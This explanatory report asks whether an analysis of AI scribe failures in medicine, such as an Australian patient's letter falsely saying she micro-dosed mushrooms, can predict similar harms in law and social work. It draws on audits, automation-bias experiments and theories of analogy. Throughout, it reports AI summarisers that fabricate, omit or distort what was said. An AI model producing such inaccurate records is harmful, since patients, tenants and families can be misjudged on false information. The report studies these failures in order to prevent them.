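# Using a failure analysis from one field to predict AI harms in another, tested in medicine, law and social work

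## What it means to predict AI harm from a failure elsewhere

Predicting AI harm from a failure elsewhere means using an account of how an AI tool went wrong in one profession to predict what a similar tool will do in another. Medicine, law and social work are good fields for testing this because practitioners in all three now use much the same software to turn conversations into written records.

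*Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (Cockburn, 2026), published by ABC News in August 2026, describes one failure of that software in Australia. Rebecca Green had agreed to let an AI tool transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. After kidney stone surgery in March, she read in the urologist's letter to her family doctor that she micro-dosed psychedelic mushrooms, and that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. Green says she has never taken them. She was receiving workers' compensation at the time and feared that any mention of illegal drugs would hurt her case. When she complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not work out how the sentence had got there, beyond an apparent error in the "dictation or transcription process".

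Many lawyers and social workers have the same kind of AI tool as doctors, so a failure in medicine may matter to them too. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) describes AI transcription and summary tools as becoming ubiquitous in some legal circles. In December 2025 the New York City Bar Association issued a formal ethics opinion on using them with clients, which 2Civility, a site for Illinois lawyers, has since explained to its readers. In British social work, 85 local authorities were using a single AI transcription product in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), by Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. A sentence invented by one of these tools could in principle appear in a witness statement or a child protection file as easily as in a urologist's letter, but whether it will, and what would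 follow, has to be predicted.

### What an AI scribe does

An AI scribe records a conversation and drafts the note. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes tools that capture speech in the background and produce documents such as summaries or letters. *Off the Record*, a July 2026 discussion paper from the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, breaks the process into stages. A phone or computer captures the audio, and a speech recognition model transcribes it. A large language model, a program that produces text by estimating which word is likely to come next, then turns the transcript into a structured note. Both models work by probability, so both can produce a plausible wrong answer.

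A language model summary is a new piece of writing. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask whether a product draws its summary directly from the transcript or combines information to create something new. In the second kind of summary, a sentence may not match anything anyone said and still read as smoothly as one that does.

In a November 2025 survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, 40% of respondents regularly used AI scribes, up from 22% in August 2024 (Gefen, 2026, *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*). In England, the patient watchdog Healthwatch found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. There are 27 products in use there, and none is regulated as a medical device (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

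### From one failure to a pattern

A failure mode is a specific way that a step in a process can go wrong, such as a draft containing a fact that nobody mentioned. "AI is unreliable" is too general to be a failure mode because it doesn't specify a step or how that step fails.

A failure analysis is an account of how a particular failure arose, from its causes through each step to its effects. The analysis of Green's case is incomplete because the effects are on record but the urologist never established the cause. Australia's regulator of medical practitioners told the ABC that clinicians must always check a scribe's output. Green concluded that her doctor had not, but the urologist's published explanation neither confirms this nor rules it out.

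A failure pattern is a failure analysis with the particulars removed, so that it describes a causal path that could recur elsewhere. If an analyst removes the details about mushrooms, kidneys and Australia, what remains is an AI draft containing a false statement, a check that did not stop it, and a reader who might act on it. The analyst has to judge how much to remove, because a pattern with too much detail is useful only to urologists, while one with too little, such as "software makes mistakes", applies to every profession but is too general to be useful.

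The source field is where the failure was analysed, and the target field is the one the prediction is about. In Green's case, medicine is the source, and law and social work are the targets. These roles aren't fixed, so a case from social work could equally be a source for medicine.

Anyone who checks a prediction also has to decide when the harm counts as having happened. An incident is an event that caused harm, a near miss is an event that almost did, and a hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly cause harm. OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes incidents from hazards in much the same way, though there are competing official definitions. A clinic that sends out AI-drafted letters without reading them has a hazard. A social worker who deletes an invented statement before filing the document has had a near miss. Green's letter is harder to classify. It was an incident because it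 caused her real distress, but it was a near miss for the harm she feared most, since no report suggests that she lost any compensation.

Near misses matter to forecasters because they are failures that somebody caught, but they usually go unrecorded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, and near-miss reporting is among its main design questions. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

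### Four things a prediction can claim

The weakest prediction is that a failure can happen in the target field, and a single case is enough to confirm it. Parker reports that social workers had caught false reports of suicidal ideation in AI-drafted documents. In Social Work Today, a social worker describes what may be the same episode: "at no point did the client actually, you know, talk about suicidal ideation". Someone who had read about an invented drug habit in medicine and predicted a similarly serious invention in social work would have been right.

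That success has limited value because the prediction was only that such errors can happen, not how often. Parker calls the sample small-scale and doesn't report how many documents contained the errors. If two councils each produced 10,000 AI summaries a year, an invented suicide risk might appear in one summary at the first council and 500 at the second. The prediction would be correct for both, but it would barely help a manager decide how many hours of checking to pay for.

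A forecaster can also claim to know how the failure arises. Green's case confirms that a false statement can reach a medical letter, but how it got there is unknown. The speech recognition may have misheard a word, the language model may have made something up, or the slip may have come in dictation. The remedy depends on the cause, since a better microphone might help with misheard words but not with invented ones. The cause is clearer in some other cases. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and audited the 565 resulting notes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note contained a physical examination section describing the rash. A misheard word can hardly explain that section, because the tool had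 rewritten the patient's history as an examination.

We can know the path without knowing how often the failure occurs. The same audit found notes that recorded a treatment as delivered even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it. The path is easy to follow, but all the examples came from one consultation, so we can't estimate a rate from them.

Predictions from one field to another are weakest on how often a failure will occur, because the source field may have no settled rate. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes. When they had a fifth of the notes reviewed again, using the same model and evidence but a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors that passed review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. Rates also change over time. Sean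 Stevens, a Perth doctor who advises a scribe company, told Cockburn that three years ago he corrected several things in every transcription and that he now makes about one correction in every third or fourth. A forecaster who had applied the old rate to another profession would have been badly wrong, even though the same kind of failure still occurred.

The last claim is about gravity, meaning how much harm follows. The same sentence can have different effects depending on who reads it next. A family doctor who knows Green well might query the mushrooms and strike them out, while an insurer's lawyer would have good reason to keep them in. *Is AI A-OK*, an article on the legal position of general practitioners, points out that when doctor and patient dispute what happened in a consultation, courts often prefer the doctor's evidence where the medical record supports it. Parker raises a similar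 worry about social work, where faulty content could feed into court proceedings. The OECD treats risk as a function of probability and severity, so a forecaster who can say only that a failure is possible, and how it could happen, cannot yet state a risk.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a law firm's risk team lists 40 failure modes before the firm starts using a scribe. Over the next two years, ten failure modes occur, and seven of them were on the list. The hit rate is the share of failure modes that occurred and had been listed beforehand, out of all those that occurred, which here is 70%. The other 33 entries on the list are false alarms because those failures did not occur.

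Both numbers are necessary because the team could have pushed its hit rate close to 100% by listing every mishap it could think of, leaving the partners with several hundred warnings and no idea which to act on. The audit by Fox and colleagues gives a sense of the proportions, although it looked for errors in finished notes rather than forecasting them. Their AI reviewers proposed 13,678 candidate errors. Of these, 5,898 passed a filter for importance, and 618, about one in 22 of the original candidates, survived a panel of AI models instructed to refute whatever they defensibly could.

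Even false alarms are hard to identify. A physician co-author reviewed nine candidates that the panel had rejected despite rating them important, and judged all nine to be genuine failures. In a forecast, a failure may also have occurred without anyone noticing. Green found hers by reading her own letter. Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told Cockburn that patients often learn of such errors only by chance. Some apparent false alarms are probably undetected hits, and some misses are never counted, which makes the hit rate look better than it is. A forecaster can at least specify the period and place in advance, so that a failed prediction can't be excused indefinitely as something that hasn't happened yet.

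How specifically an entry is worded also matters. NHS England's guidance lists "incorrect information or context" among the clinical hazards of scribes. Almost any false statement in a note would count as a hit for that entry, so a hit is weak evidence that the guidance predicted the harm. The entry would not have led anyone to look for invented drug use in a letter to a family doctor.

### Fit and foresight

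This arithmetic means little unless the forecaster wrote the prediction down before the failures were known. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025) meets that condition for Green's case. It came out in September 2025, about six months before Green's surgery, and told clinicians to watch for hallucinations (content that an AI system makes up) and to review all AI summaries promptly. The prediction was correct, but it was only that such a failure can happen.

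The Digital Rights Watch paper comes closer to the facts of Green's case. Its table of risks includes fabricated clinical details that nobody discussed in the consultation, leading to false conditions in the patient's record. But the paper appeared in July 2026, after the error and before the ABC's report, so the entry was a prediction of her case, rather than a description of it, only if Digital Rights Watch had not already heard about it.

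Much of what looks like prediction describes errors that are already known. *AI scribes in practice*, by the medical insurer Avant, lists errors that doctors had met: a "no" that became a "yes", olmesartan in place of irbesartan, a cancer placed in the wrong breast, and a missing "not" that left a patient recorded as having epilepsy. Anyone who builds a failure pattern from that list and then checks it against the same list will necessarily find that it fits. Checking it against a second document may not help either. According to Cockburn, the Digital Rights Watch paper also includes a cancer placed in the wrong breast and a mistaken record of epilepsy, and these look very much like the same two cases.

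An analyst who already knows the cases can choose which details to leave out of the pattern. Suppose the pattern begins with "the summary contains an invented fact", but the next summary omits an allergy. The analyst can widen the wording to "the summary contains an error", and the case fits. If the wording can always be changed this way, no case can count against the pattern, so its agreement with past cases doesn't show that it can predict new ones. Fixing and dating the wording in advance prevents this.

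Dates can also contradict the assumption about which field is the source and which is the target. Parker wrote about the invented suicidal ideation in February 2026, a month before Green's operation. A reader could have taken social work as the source field, predicted that a medical letter would contain an invented and damaging personal fact, and been right. But the prediction would have added very little, because the Australian Commission had already warned doctors about made-up content. A prediction from another field is useful only when it identifies a harm that the target field had not already identified.

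The audit by Fox and colleagues comes closer to a fair test of such lists, at least within medicine. They sorted their verified failures into classes taken from published lists of scribe errors, and only one failure mode, the retracted treatment, did not fit any class. This result favors the lists, but eleven of the twelve search passes each targeted one known failure mode and only the twelfth was open to others, so the search was more likely to find failures already on the lists.

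## How an unreviewed AI summary leads to bad advice

An AI summary leads to bad advice when it contains an error that nobody corrects and somebody later acts on. This takes several steps, from the original conversation to the people who may read the record years later. In an invented case, a tenant tells her lawyer that she signed a lease only because the landlord had promised to fix the heating. An AI tool summarises the meeting and leaves out the promise.

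| Step | What must be true for the failure to continue | The tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | A later decision will depend on what it contains | The tenant mentions the promise once, in passing |
| Summary with an error | The tool invents, drops or alters something that matters | The summary covers the lease but not the promise |
| Review | Nobody checks the summary, or the check misses the error | The lawyer skims it two days later and approves it |
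| Adoption | Someone files the summary as a record or bases advice on it | A colleague uses it to draft an advice letter |
| Decision | Someone decides differently, and worse, than they would have with correct information | The tenant drops her claim |
| Harm | Nobody reverses the decision in time | The deadline for suing passes |
| Reuse | Later readers trust the record and don't go back to the source | A new lawyer reads the file and gives the same advice |

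The failure could have ended earlier if the lawyer had checked the summary against the recording, or if the tenant had asked why the letter didn't mention the heating. Rebecca Green's case got as far as adoption, but no report suggests that anyone acted on the false sentence about mushrooms.

One uncorrected error can enter many records. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) measured how accurately AI models describe police body-camera video. Even among models that ranked well, the footage did not support 13.6% to 29.5% of the events they predicted, and they attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The system was experimental, but the paper says that if a police force adopted it without requiring anyone to catch such errors, they could end up in records including incident reports, prosecution case summaries and misconduct records.

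Whether an adopted error changes a decision depends partly on what else the decision-maker knows. A judge who hears from both sides has other chances to learn about the landlord's promise, while a tenant who relies on her lawyer's letter may have none. Summaries can influence people who have little other information. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people who read original product reviews said they would buy the product in 52% of cases, compared with 84% for people who read AI summaries of the reviews. This shows influence rather than harm, since an extra purchase isn't necessarily a bad decision.

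Reuse makes the error harder to correct because each new reader is further from the conversation. *From Weapons to Events* points out that to contest an AI-generated claim, a person must know that an AI generated it and have both the footage it came from and the log of the model's output. The professional who approved the text may not be able to help, because people misremember which texts they created with AI, as Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Memory Gap*.

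### Fabrication, omission and distortion

A summary can be wrong in three ways. It can include content with no basis in the source (fabrication), leave out relevant content (omission), or change the meaning of content (distortion).

All three appeared in a test by Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), reported in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. The test used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips were identical except that one showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, under instructions to be factual and neutral and to write at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

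SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) also reports that every summary contained between seven and 21 mistakes and that, on average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Sixty percent added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. One distorted the pedestrian's movement, stating that the pedestrian had shifted position slightly without entering the road, when the clip shows the pedestrian walking into the road.

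Two cartoons and one prompt can't give a general error rate, and models differ widely. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) ran five models through 100 scenarios and counted the answers that silently left out a critical item. With neutral settings, the rate ranged from 3% for GPT-6 Luna to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In one condition where the assistant had stored a user's preferences in its memory, the rate was 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Two offices using the same kind of tool could therefore have very different numbers of omissions, depending on the model and what it has stored about the user.

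Omissions are harder to notice than inventions for a reader who sees only the summary. An invented drug habit may surprise the reader, who can then ask about it. The advice letter that leaves out the landlord's promise reads as a complete account of an ordinary lease, so the reader has to know already what should be there to notice the gap. Few forms have a box for a landlord's promises, but a form sometimes helps with more standard information, because an empty box marked "allergies" shows that something may be missing.

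A reviewer who has the transcript can find fabrications by checking each sentence of the summary against it. Finding omissions takes longer, because the reviewer has to go through the whole transcript and check whether each important point appears in the summary. For an hour's meeting, this could use up most of the time that the tool saved. A reviewer can also miss a distortion, because a search of the transcript will turn up a passage on the same subject, and a hurried reviewer may accept the summary's sentence without comparing the meanings.

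### Absent, nominal and effective review

Review is absent when no one checks the summary, nominal when someone checks it but misses the error, and effective when someone checks it and catches the error. These terms describe what happened to a particular error, not how conscientious the reviewer was. If a lawyer deletes an invented date but doesn't notice that the summary omits the landlord's promise, the review was effective for the date and nominal for the promise.

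Nominal review is hard for an organisation to detect because careful and hurried readers both leave behind an approved document. The number of approvals therefore doesn't show how many errors got through. A manager could find out by comparing a sample of approved summaries with the recordings, or by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers miss.

Checks can fail because correcting a mistake takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

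Telling staff to distrust the tool may not be enough, because a person can distrust a summary and still not check it. For this reason, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares earlier experiments, treats skepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. A person can even distrust a summary, believe they have ignored it, and follow it anyway. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it the more influential. A warning to be skeptical would have done little for these participants because they were already skeptical.

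### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots work with both instruments and computers that interpret them.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

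The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted it. They also underestimated how reliable the aid was, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

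Human-factors researchers call the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed instructions commission errors. An omission error is a person's failure to do something, but information missing from a summary can cause one. If a summary leaves out an allergy, the reader may do nothing about it, like a student whose aid gave no alert. If it contains an invented drug habit, the reader may act on it. The students could have checked the gauges, but a reader who has only the summary would have to ask for the source.

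In the same experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid caused new errors but prevented more, which is a reason not to abandon such tools.

Trained professionals are susceptible too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Five other indicators of an engine fire were available, and the same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

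Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A supervisor's check is therefore likely to be better than a trainee's, but even the most experienced readers in this experiment misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

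The bias also appears with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model for diagnosis showed automation bias when the model was wrong. People may trust fluent, confident prose more than a warning light, but the review of clinical reasoning found no study that had tested this directly. There is better evidence on the effort of checking. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to confirm independently. We would therefore expect people to check summaries of long, complicated conversations least carefully.

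People don't always defer to AI, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the US Military Academy and the general public identified images with AI advice. One group followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Someone reviewing a summary usually reads the AI's version before forming their own, so the low rates may not carry over. The experiment also didn't test what people do when the AI leaves something out.

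### Review by someone who was there

The second half of the study by Sim and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that doctors, lawyers and social workers will remember what was said in a conversation and notice when the AI's summary differs. Expecting this of them seems reasonable, because they often have an advantage over the radiologists and pilots in having taken part in the conversation.

Participants watched one of the two clips of the red car. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and then answered 12 questions about the original video, each with two possible answers. The key question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Some participants read a summary that named the correct sign, and others read one that named the wrong sign. After attention checks, 328 people remained in the analysis. Of those who read the correct summary, 83.6% chose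 the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

Someone who had forgotten the sign would have been right about half the time by guessing, so a result below 50% suggests that many people had replaced the sign they saw with the one they read about. *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026), an article on a Russian medical news site, reports that participants answered the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, so they had not forgotten the clip as a whole. It also reports that a label made no significant difference. After a misleading summary, 46.3% of those who thought an AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had.

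Once a reviewer has read the summary, their memory is not an independent check on it. A social worker who opens an AI draft two days after a home visit may read that the father was shouting, when it was the uncle, and then remember the father shouting. The draft will seem accurate because it matches the memory it just changed. The social worker can then approve it in good faith, and could later repeat the mistake under oath.

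The experiment has several limits. As SmarterArticles notes, the researchers planted the wrong sign themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model's own mistakes alter memories. Participants had to remember a short cartoon rather than correct a document, and a doctor who has examined a patient has more to remember than a viewer does. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes another experiment, which found a weaker effect. People read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary raised false memories only slightly, and not clearly beyond chance, while a misleading chatbot raised them more.

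The result also concerns only one kind of error, the distortion of a detail such as a road sign. Nobody in the experiment read a summary that left out the collision, an omission that someone who had watched a car hit a pedestrian would probably notice. People who were present may therefore notice when a central event is missing but miss a plausible change to a detail. Such details can matter a great deal in professional records. For example, whether the driver faced a stop sign or a yield sign could decide who was at fault.

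Reviewers can protect themselves by writing down the main points before they open the draft, so that they can compare it with a record the AI has not influenced. They can also check the recording or transcript for anything a decision will depend on. Timing probably matters too. SmarterArticles reports that in the 1978 experiments on which the new study was modelled, misleading information harmed recall more when people met it just before the memory test than right after the event. This supports the Australian Commission's advice to review AI summaries promptly, although prompt review helps only if the reviewer compares the draft with what happened.

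### Counting the harmful decisions

The steps can be turned into a rough forecast:

**Expected harmful decisions = summaries × share with a material error × share of those missed in review × share relied on × share that change the decision for the worse**

A material error is one that could affect a decision, which excludes spelling mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office produces 1,000 summaries a year and 100 of them (10%) contain a material error. Reviewers miss 50 of those 100 (50%), someone relies on 20 of the 50 that were missed (40%), and 5 of those 20 (25%) change a decision for the worse. The office should therefore expect five harmful decisions a year.

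Halving any one of the shares halves the result, so the office can reduce harm without waiting for a better model. If it misses 25% of errors instead of 50%, it can expect 2.5 harmful decisions a year with the same software. But if the office finds the tool so convenient that it summarises twice as many meetings, and nothing else changes, it can expect twice as many harmful decisions.

The formula counts harmful decisions but not their severity, so a missed court deadline and a wasted phone call each count as one. It ignores reuse. If two more people later rely on the same record in the same way, the 50 errors that review missed could lead to 15 harmful decisions rather than five. It also doesn't subtract the mistakes people would have made in their own notes, which the flight simulator results suggest could be the larger number.

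Real figures for successive steps exist for an older technology. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of all cases led to unnecessary drugs. Roughly two in five of the missed errors therefore made a patient's treatment worse, compared with one in ten in the invented office.

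### Why the links may not be independent

The multiplication is correct if each share is measured on the errors that reached that step. But a forecaster may have to take the error rate from one study and the detection rate from another, which can give the wrong answer because the same circumstances often affect several steps.

For a second invented example, suppose that half of the office's 1,000 summaries cover simple meetings and half cover complicated ones. Failure is more likely at three steps for the complicated meetings, because a long transcript is harder to summarise, harder to check and more tempting to skip.

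| | Simple meetings | Complicated meetings | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 500 | 500 | |
| Share with a material error | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Share missed in review | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Share relied on | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Share that change the decision for the worse | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of four harmful decisions. Calculating the two groups separately gives about seven, nearly all from complicated meetings. The first estimate is too low because it doesn't account for most errors occurring in the summaries that people are least able to check.

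A more accurate tool can also make reviewers less careful. Reviewers who find a mistake in every draft have a reason to keep reading closely, but they may stop if they find one only in every fiftieth draft. If a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, but reviewers relax and miss all the errors instead of half, 1,000 summaries will still contain 50 uncorrected errors. The memory experiment suggests that an error can also weaken the reviewer's ability to detect it.

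Some connections work in the opposite direction. Reviewers may be more likely to notice the most alarming errors, leaving errors that are milder than average and less likely to change a decision. We can't tell in advance which effect will be larger. An office that wants a reliable estimate would do better to follow one batch of summaries from the recording to the final decision than to multiply averages from separate studies.

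## When a failure analysis carries over to another field

The case for expecting a medical AI failure to recur in law or social work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The same kind of tool makes the same kinds of error.
2. People in every profession tend to over-trust fluent text.
3. Every profession has a step where a summary feeds a decision.
4. Therefore, the failure will recur.

The best reason to expect errors to carry over is that the tools share their parts. A speech recognition model and a language model produce the draft whether the speaker is a patient or a tenant. In the experiment with the red car, two companies' models left the collision out of nearly every summary, and the clips had nothing to do with any profession. But errors also depend on what the tool has to produce. The scribe that invented a physical examination was writing a medical note, which normally has a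 section for one. A lawyer's note has no such section, but a tool might fill a heading such as "advice given" with advice the lawyer never gave. So the broad types of error (fabrication, omission and distortion) should appear in every field, though a specific failure may not.

Experiments have found over-trust, or automation bias, in students, pilots, radiologists and physicians, whose training and equipment have little in common. However, most of those experiments used alerts or images rather than prose, and none tested lawyers or social workers. The cadets and members of the public who gave their own answer first seldom followed wrong advice. Over-trust also matters less where somebody has a reason to be suspicious, such as an opposing lawyer who is paid to look for mistakes in a doubtful witness statement.

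The third premise, that summaries feed decisions, is weak because it seems to hold in every profession. It is true of a tenant who has only her lawyer's letter, but also of a surgeon who has a letter, two scans and the patient in front of her. The failure requires a decision-maker who relies on the summary and little else. If the premise specified this, it would no longer be obviously true of every profession.

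Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises show that each profession has the conditions for the failure, but those conditions must also occur together in the same case. They therefore support only the weak prediction that the failure can recur. To predict more than that, a forecaster needs an account of when a finding from one place holds in another, and philosophers and statisticians have several.

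### What makes an analogy strong

In an argument by analogy, a source and a target are alike in some known ways, and we conclude that the target probably shares a further feature of the source. We can't judge such an argument by counting similarities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Medicine and law share long training, licensing bodies and confidential clients, but none of these makes an AI tool more likely to omit a landlord's promise.

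Some similarities even weaken a prediction. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars was more likely to have supported it. Similarly, if doctors and lawyers must both approve AI drafts, the two professions are more alike, but that approval can stop the failure. An advice service where no professional approves the drafts is less like a hospital, yet the failure may be more likely there.

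In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good analogy in science. The source and target must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally linked in the source to the feature being predicted, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that link. By her standard, the analogy between heat and a flowing fluid became unacceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

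Critics have found Hesse's account too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods, but the prediction was reasonable. Hesse also left "essential" undefined, and which properties are essential depends on what someone is trying to predict.

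Paul Bartha's later account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, deals with this by starting from the source alone. The person making the argument first states exactly how the source's known features lead to the further one, which shows what the connection depends on. They then check whether the target is known to lack any of those things. Rebecca Green's case does badly on this test because the cause of the error is unknown, so nobody can say what the error depended on or whether the same conditions exist in a law firm. The invented physical examination is a better source because its cause is clearer.

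English negligence law shows how a difference between cases can break an analogy. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The deciding factor was whether somebody could have checked before the harm occurred, even though a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is. The same question applies to anyone who receives an AI summary without the recording.

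The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can settle these questions. In his view, local facts justify each analogy. Galileo could infer that the moon has mountains from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight because shadows form there as they do on earth, not because of a general rule about similarity. Bartha (2020) agrees that analogical reasoning has no universal formal scheme. But if Norton is entirely right, there is little general advice to give about most analogies. Many good analogies show only that an idea is worth investigating, so a forecaster can reasonably take a middle position and use Hesse's and Bartha's conditions to decide what to investigate, without expecting them to produce a probability.

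### Support conditions

Small classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, so California introduced them too, and the policy failed. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, explain that California acted so quickly and on such a large scale that schools had to hire less experienced teachers and take space from other activities that had helped children to read. Smaller classes needed enough good teachers and rooms, which Tennessee had and California lacked.

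In a failure analysis, support conditions are the local circumstances without which the cause does not lead to the failure. Hardie and Cartwright call them helping factors. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) requires evidence that the cause can play the same role in both places, and that a complete set of support conditions is present for at least some individuals in the new place. The phrase "some individuals" matters because a failure may still harm the clients of a few offices without good safeguards, even when most of the profession has them.

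The difficulty is knowing how specifically to describe the cause. A nutrition programme that had worked elsewhere gave food and counselling to mothers in Bangladesh. Cartwright's *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance* reports that a World Bank evaluation found no significant effect on infants' nutrition. Families often gave the child the extra food in place of its usual share, which went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in some households the mother-in-law ran the women's domain. "Help the mother" was too specific a description of what had worked. "Help whoever controls the child's food" might have been right in both places, and a programme based on it would have gone to different people in Bangladesh.

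Cartwright calls the search for the right description vertical, because it moves up and down a ladder of abstraction, and the search for other necessary factors horizontal. Applying a failure pattern to another field requires both. "A doctor signs a letter unread" is too specific for social work, but "someone with authority approves a draft without comparing it with the source" could also describe a social work manager. The analyst then still has to look for whatever else the failure needs, such as a reader who can't access the recording.

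One act can also fit two descriptions that imply opposite effects. In Cartwright's example, British child welfare officials may press fathers to attend parenting classes. The pressure could leave a carer better informed, which should help the child, or humiliate him publicly, which might harm the child. Human review of an AI summary is similar. It is a check on the draft, but the reviewer's signature also leads later readers to trust the record. In an office where reviewers miss most errors, the signature still reassures readers even though the review has corrected little.

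Cartwright's rule is that "it's not evidence for us without evidence that it's evidence". Seeing a thousand white swans doesn't help predict the colour of a bird that isn't a swan. By this rule, a hospital's experience with AI summaries is relevant to a council only if someone has reason to think the council has the missing pieces too.

Hardie and Cartwright were writing about policies that people want to succeed, which a missing support condition can undermine. When the outcome is a failure that people want to avoid, a missing support condition can prevent it, so a list of support conditions also shows where to intervene. They also recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that a plan has failed and asks how, though they admit that it has little theory behind it. A team predicting a failure can instead imagine that the failure never happened in its office and ask what stopped it.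 If the team can't name anything, the office may have no safeguard against that failure.

### The extrapolator's circle

Checking support conditions takes knowledge of the target, which creates a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes Steel's statement of it from *Across the Boundaries*. People extrapolate because they can't study the target fully, but they may need the knowledge they lack to show that the source is a good guide. Suppose a law firm wants to know whether its reviewers miss as many errors as doctors do. It could plant errors in its own summaries and count how many the reviewers miss, but then it would have its own figure and wouldn't need the doctors'.

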